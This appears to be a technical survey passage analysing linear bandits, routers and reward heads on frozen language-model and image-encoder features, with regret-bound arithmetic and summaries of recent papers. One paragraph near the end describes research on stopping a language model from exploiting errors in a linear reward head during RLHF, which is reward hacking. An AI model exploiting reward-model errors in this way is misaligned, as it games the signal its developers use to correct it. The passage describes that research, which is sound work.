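Mistral-7B, an open language model with 7 billion weights, has d = 4,096 features in its last layer. If a linear bandit uses them for T = 10,000 rounds, d√T is 409,600. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible loss is 10,000, so a bound of this order is uninformative. The bound would fall below the largest possible loss only after d² rounds, or about 17 million.

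Strongly correlated features can have an effective dimension much smaller than 4,096. Ignoring constants, the bound is informative after T = 10,000 rounds only if the effective dimension is below √T = 100, and the constants make this requirement much stricter. The table applies the full regret bound for the optimistic algorithm to rewards of 0 or 1 (so σ = 0.5), with λ = S = 1, δ = 0.05 and feature vectors of length 1.

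| Directions the data use evenly | Effective dimension | d√T | Full regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 2,500 |
| 7 | 5.5 | 700 | 9,600 |
| 64 | 35 | 6,400 | 51,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 10,000 | 72,000 |
| 4,096 | 550 | 409,600 | 737,000 |

The full bound is thus informative only if the effective dimension is below about six. With all 4,096 directions in use, the confidence interval for a typical input has a half-width of about 20, even though the reward must lie between 0 and 1. The √(dT) bound for a limited number of actions is 6,400 without its logarithmic factors, but above 10,000 with them. Such a bandit may still do well, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

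### A bandit that chooses an agent's tools

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OLIVIA*, put a linear bandit on top of a language model that works as an agent. The agent alternates between writing a thought, calling a tool and reading the result. Just before it names a tool, the model's last hidden state u summarises the task and the history so far. The unmodified model scores each tool a by a weighted sum w_a·u, so its choice of tool is already linear in u. OLIVIA replaces the fixed weights w_a with a head θ_a that it updates during use:

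1. Every tool starts with the identity matrix as its V. Its head starts as the average of the model's embeddings of the words in the tool's name.
2. At each step, the algorithm computes θ_a·u + α√(uᵀV_a⁻¹u) for every available tool and calls the one with the highest total.
3. The reward is 1 if the reference solution still needs that tool, and 0 otherwise.
4. The algorithm updates the matrix and head of that tool only, by ridge regression.

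The next table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of chosen tools that were correct with the share of correct tools that were chosen. ReAct is the same agent without learning, and CLIN keeps written notes on earlier tasks.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B: ReAct / CLIN / OLIVIA | Mistral-7B: ReAct / CLIN / OLIVIA |
|---|---|---|
| ToolBench | 0.520 / 0.553 / 0.585 | 0.386 / 0.394 / 0.420 |
| TaskBench | 0.174 / 0.211 / 0.205 | 0.178 / 0.193 / 0.208 |
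| TaskBench-MM | 0.162 / 0.170 / 0.178 | 0.146 / 0.127 / 0.207 |
| BFCL | 0.272 / 0.307 / 0.366 | 0.281 / 0.324 / 0.352 |

OLIVIA had the best score in seven of the eight comparisons, and its gain over ReAct ranged from 0.016 to 0.094. However, the rewards came from reference solutions, which a deployed agent would not have. Learning could also be slow. In one run, the agent was asked twice to shorten a web link. It called six film and video tools in episode 3, and in episode 935 it called three more wrong tools before finding all three correct ones.

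Yu and colleagues prove no regret bound. They measure regret only on artificial data whose rewards are linear by construction. The theory of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues would allow hidden states that depend on earlier actions, but three problems remain even apart from the width of the features:

- Each tool has its own head, so the number of weights is 4,096 times the number of tools for Mistral-7B.
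- Regret would compare each choice with the best tool in the situation the agent had reached. It would not count the harm from a choice that leads to a worse situation.
- The link example used α = 0.1, while the theorem requires at least 1.2 from the first round, for rewards of 0 or 1 and δ = 0.05.

Fitting the data also cannot show whether a linear head is adequate. With 500 observations whose hidden states are linearly independent, some head with 4,096 weights fits all 500 outcomes exactly, whatever they are. Testing realizability would require held-out data, and even those could show only how often large errors occur.

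### Fewer features learn faster but reach a lower ceiling

In *When Do We Need LLMs?*, Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026) varied the number of features directly. They ran LinUCB, the optimistic algorithm with one head per action, on text embeddings of between 2 and 768 numbers. Some were *Matryoshka* embeddings, trained with a loss that keeps them usable when cut off after the first few numbers. In the language tasks, the algorithm had to assign a message to a category, such as one of 77 types of bank complaint, and learned only whether its choice was right.

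Accuracy rose quickly with 2 to 16 features but levelled off at a low value. With up to 768 features, it rose more slowly and ended higher. The theory predicts this if a short embedding leaves a large approximation error and a long one leaves many weights to learn. At full length, the complaint task has 77 × 768 weights, or about 59,000. Despite that, the linear bandits often matched or outperformed agents that queried a language model at every step.

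A separate test with artificial film recommendations shows that it is hard to predict whether a linear head will be good enough. LinUCB's regret was 14% of a random policy's when the reward was linear. When the reward was piecewise linear, it was 61% and kept growing in proportion to time. When the reward was built from sines and exponentials, it was 8%, the lowest of all the methods. Berdica and colleagues say that formally bounding when embeddings are sufficient is an important open problem.

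### Learning which embedding model to use

If no single set of frozen features suits every input, an algorithm can learn which set to use for each input. *Policy Regret for Embedding Model Routing* (Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet, 2026) studies a search engine with M embedding models. For each query q, the algorithm picks one model to recommend an item. It then observes a noisy reward for that item only, and does not see what the other models would have recommended.

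The reward is roughly linear in the products of query features and item features. With 768 of each, there are about 590,000 weights. For T rounds and M models, the known bound for the resulting linear bandit is of order √(590,000·T·log M·log T), even if the algorithm knows how each model works and the linear form is exact. With eight models, this bound falls below the largest possible loss only after about 20 million rounds.

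Dai and colleagues reduce the problem by assuming that each model compares queries and items in a space of only s dimensions. If a model's preferences between items are weak, its average recommendation shifts about linearly with the query. The reward is linear in the query and in the item, so a model's expected reward is approximately

(a term shared by all models) + qᵀW_m q

where W_m is a matrix of rank at most 2s. The router therefore picks model m with probability proportional to exp(qᵀW_m q). It learns the matrices by a form of gradient descent that favours low rank. Contexts may be arbitrary, and the regret bound is of order s√(MT log T). For eight models and 10,000 rounds, this is below 10,000 if s is at most 11, ignoring constants.

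But this bound is for *linearized* regret, which is computed from the slope of the loss at the current matrices rather than from the reward actually lost. Linearized regret can be much smaller than actual regret. Suppose the router sends a query to the better of two models with probability 0.0001. It then loses almost all of Δ, the difference in reward between the models, in every round. But the loss is nearly flat there, so the linearized regret per round, relative to a router that picks the better model with probability 0.9999, is only about 0.002Δ. Dai and colleagues leave a bound on the actual regret as an open question.

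They do test how well their class of routers fits real data. Using 97,345 shopping queries and eight embedding models, they compare the best router of each type with one that always picks the best model for each query. Average reward is lower by 0.035 for a single fixed model, 0.030 for a router with linear scores and 0.011 for one with quadratic scores.

These figures may overstate the quadratic router's performance. It has about 2.4 million parameters, or 24 per query, and the comparison appears to use the same queries for fitting and scoring. The largest improvement from linear scores, 96%, occurred in a category with only 169 queries, where even the linear router has 6,144 weights. Across all queries, the improvement was 14%.

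### Exploring with the language model itself

A language model can also choose among its own possible responses, which are far too many to list. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, analyse this case for policies of the form

π_θ(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)·exp(θ·φ(x, y)/τ)

where x is the prompt, y the response, π₀ the pretrained model and φ a fixed feature map. The goal is to maximise reward minus τ times the divergence from π₀, and the theory assumes that the best policy has this form. The differences between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt are then exactly linear in φ, so this is again realizability.

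The analysis counts the responses that someone has to grade separately from those the model has to generate. The number generated depends on the base model's *coverage* C, the largest factor by which the best policy makes any response more likely than π₀ does. (This is unrelated to the coverage of intervals.) If C is 1,000, it may take about 1,000 samples from the base model to find a good response by chance.

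An earlier algorithm needs a number of grades of order d²/ε² to come within ε of the best policy, however large C is, but nobody knows how to run it efficiently. Foster and colleagues prove that generation cannot avoid the dependence on C. Any algorithm that grades fewer than an eighth of all possible responses may have to generate a number of order

min(exp(τ²d/2), exp(1/(2τ)), C)

In the proof, one hidden response earns a high reward. An algorithm can either guess the direction of θ, which takes exponentially many attempts in d, or sample from the base model until the response appears. For d = 4,096, the expression peaks at e⁸, or about 3,000, when τ = 1/16, so the theorem doesn't show that exploration is impractical at this width.

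Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, works in two phases. First it generates many pairs of responses but requests grades only for pairs whose feature difference points in a poorly covered direction, as measured by φᵀV⁻¹φ. The number of such pairs depends on d but not on C. It then repeatedly fits a linear reward model, samples responses that the model favours, and has them graded. In this phase, it ignores predicted rewards in directions that the first phase did not cover. For rewards between 0 and 1, the number of grades is of order

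d² / (τ·min(ε, τ))

up to logarithms, and the number of generated responses is proportional to C times the square of this.

Good coverage therefore removes the difficulty of finding good responses, but it does not reduce the number of grades, which is about 1.7 billion for d = 4,096 and τ = ε = 0.1. It also does not guarantee that realizability holds.

Foster and colleagues also prove that, under the randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm that draws every graded response from a policy of the form π_θ can be efficient. The hypothesis is that even randomized algorithms need exponential time to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), so the theorem no longer rules out such algorithms. The lower bound involving C is on the number of samples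 and does not depend on the hypothesis.

Working token by token can reduce the amount of generation needed much further. If the best policy at most doubles the probability of each token, C can still be 2¹⁰⁰ for a 100-token response, while the coverage per token is only 2. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm in which this amount depends on the coverage per token. The algorithm requires a different form of realizability, in which the best policy is a linear adjustment of the base model at every token. A reward that is linear in the features does not guarantee this.

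### Linear reward heads

Developers often train language models against a *reward model*, which learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. In *RewardUQ* (2026), one of the tested versions is a Bayesian linear head θ on a language model's frozen features z. It predicts that people prefer the first of two responses with probability s(θ·(z₁ − z₂)), where s(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The posterior is approximately normal, and its inverse covariance is

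λI + Σ p(1 − p)(z₁ − z₂)(z₁ − z₂)ᵀ

where p is the predicted probability for each comparison. To save computation, the study leaves out the factor p(1 − p). That factor is at most 1/4, so each comparison counts at least four times too much, and where data are plentiful the widths are at most half as large as they should be. On the other hand, the study adds the widths of the two responses to get bounds on the preference, which is too cautious when the responses are similar. A tuned multiplier can correct the overall scale of the intervals but not these differences between inputs.

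The heads were trained on between 62,000 and 273,000 comparisons. They did much better on features from models that others had tuned on about 26 million preference pairs than on features from general-purpose models. On general-purpose features, methods that also adjust the network's weights did better than the linear head, which suggests that these features leave a substantial approximation error. Features from the preference-tuned models reduce that error, but if the 26 million pairs include some of the head's training data, the features are no longer independent of the outcomes in that data.

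*RewardUQ* also comes closest to measuring coverage. It groups predictions with similar bounds and checks whether the observed frequency of preferences in each group falls outside the group's average bounds. The average violation was below 0.01 for the two models examined in detail. Because this checks only group averages, the bounds can still be wrong for every response of a particular kind.

| Work | Test of the linear fit | Effective dimension | Coverage of intervals |
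|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | none on real tasks | not reported | not measured |
| Berdica and colleagues | indirect, by varying the number of features | not reported | not measured |
| Dai and colleagues | yes, for quadratic routing scores | low rank assumed | no intervals |
| *RewardUQ* | indirect, by comparing feature sources | not reported | on average over groups |

The missing effective dimensions would be easy to supply, since a computer can find the determinant of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix in seconds.

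Other work uses such heads to guide decisions. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) fits a posterior to a head with about 512 weights and uses it to choose which comparisons people should judge next. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) aims to stop a language model from exploiting errors in the reward head w. Training makes a response more likely if its reward is above the average for its group. With a linear head, the difference from the average is w·(h − h̄), where h is the response's feature vector and h̄ is the group's average feature vector. The head must therefore move at least |w·(h − h̄)|/‖h − h̄‖ before the sign of this difference changes.

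The paper compares this distance with a Bayesian version, which divides by the posterior standard deviation and so accounts for which directions the data cover. Both calculations are limited to changes to a linear head. If the true reward is not linear in the features, the sign can be wrong even when the distance is large.

### Transition models on frozen visual features

For robots, the natural counterpart is a linear model that predicts the features of the next camera image from the current image's features and the action. *RAE-NWM* (2026) tests how well such a model fits navigation data. It freezes several image encoders, fits a linear model to predict the features some steps ahead, and reports R², the share of the variance the prediction explains. R² was substantially lower for features from image compressors than for those from DINOv2, a widely used general-purpose encoder.

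R² is an average, so it does not bound ε. If 95% of the variance comes from walls and floor, a model can reach an R² of 0.95 and still miss every movement of a small obstacle. R² also does not indicate the effective dimension or whether any interval contains the true value.

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) gives a reason to expect only a partial fit. A linear readout can recover an object's position from the features even when much of their variation has nothing to do with position. In a simulation, a network trained to report the underlying variables organised its features around them only when training penalised large readout weights. Without the penalty, the readout was just as accurate, but the features still varied substantially in other directions. The paper concludes that we should probably not expect linear world models from general-purpose encoders.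 In a transition model, the head also has to learn and predict the extra variation.

The number of features can also be very large. DINOv2 divides a 224 by 224 pixel image into 256 patches, and its smallest version gives each patch 384 features. A linear model on all the patches would have 98,304 features, and V would have almost 10 billion entries. *Latent Diffusion Planning for Imitation Learning* (2025) used a nonlinear planner on a single vector of 384 DINOv2 features, and the robot never succeeded. Randomly projecting the features down to 16 raised the success rate to 44% on a simple lifting task, but only to 3% and 1% on two harder ones. The features of a learned image compressor worked much better, although compressors scored poorly in the linear test of *RAE-NWM*.

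Many current systems do not restrict themselves to linear models. DINO-WM, one of the methods collected in *stable-worldmodel* (2026), keeps DINOv2 frozen but trains a transformer to predict the next features, so confidence sets for linear heads do not apply. *SJEPA* (2026) proposes a method closer to the Bayesian last layer. It can keep a pretrained encoder fixed and apply Bayesian inference only to the transition model, which combines short formulas with an optional Gaussian process. The paper presents this as a way to check whether the features already follow simple dynamics, and notes that a frozen encoder cannot be adjusted if they do not.

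*Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025) argues theoretically that the activations of a robot control model can predict the robot's future states. The argument assumes the robot's policy is fixed, so it does not cover what would happen if a planner chose other actions.

Control theory offers finite-sample guarantees for nonlinear systems that become linear or *bilinear* in a suitable set of features. In a bilinear model, the next features also depend on products of the features and the controls. *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026) gives such guarantees for a fixed feature map and fixed fitted weights. It also describes a recent method in which a network generates new weights at every step. This makes the model more flexible, but the guarantees no longer apply.
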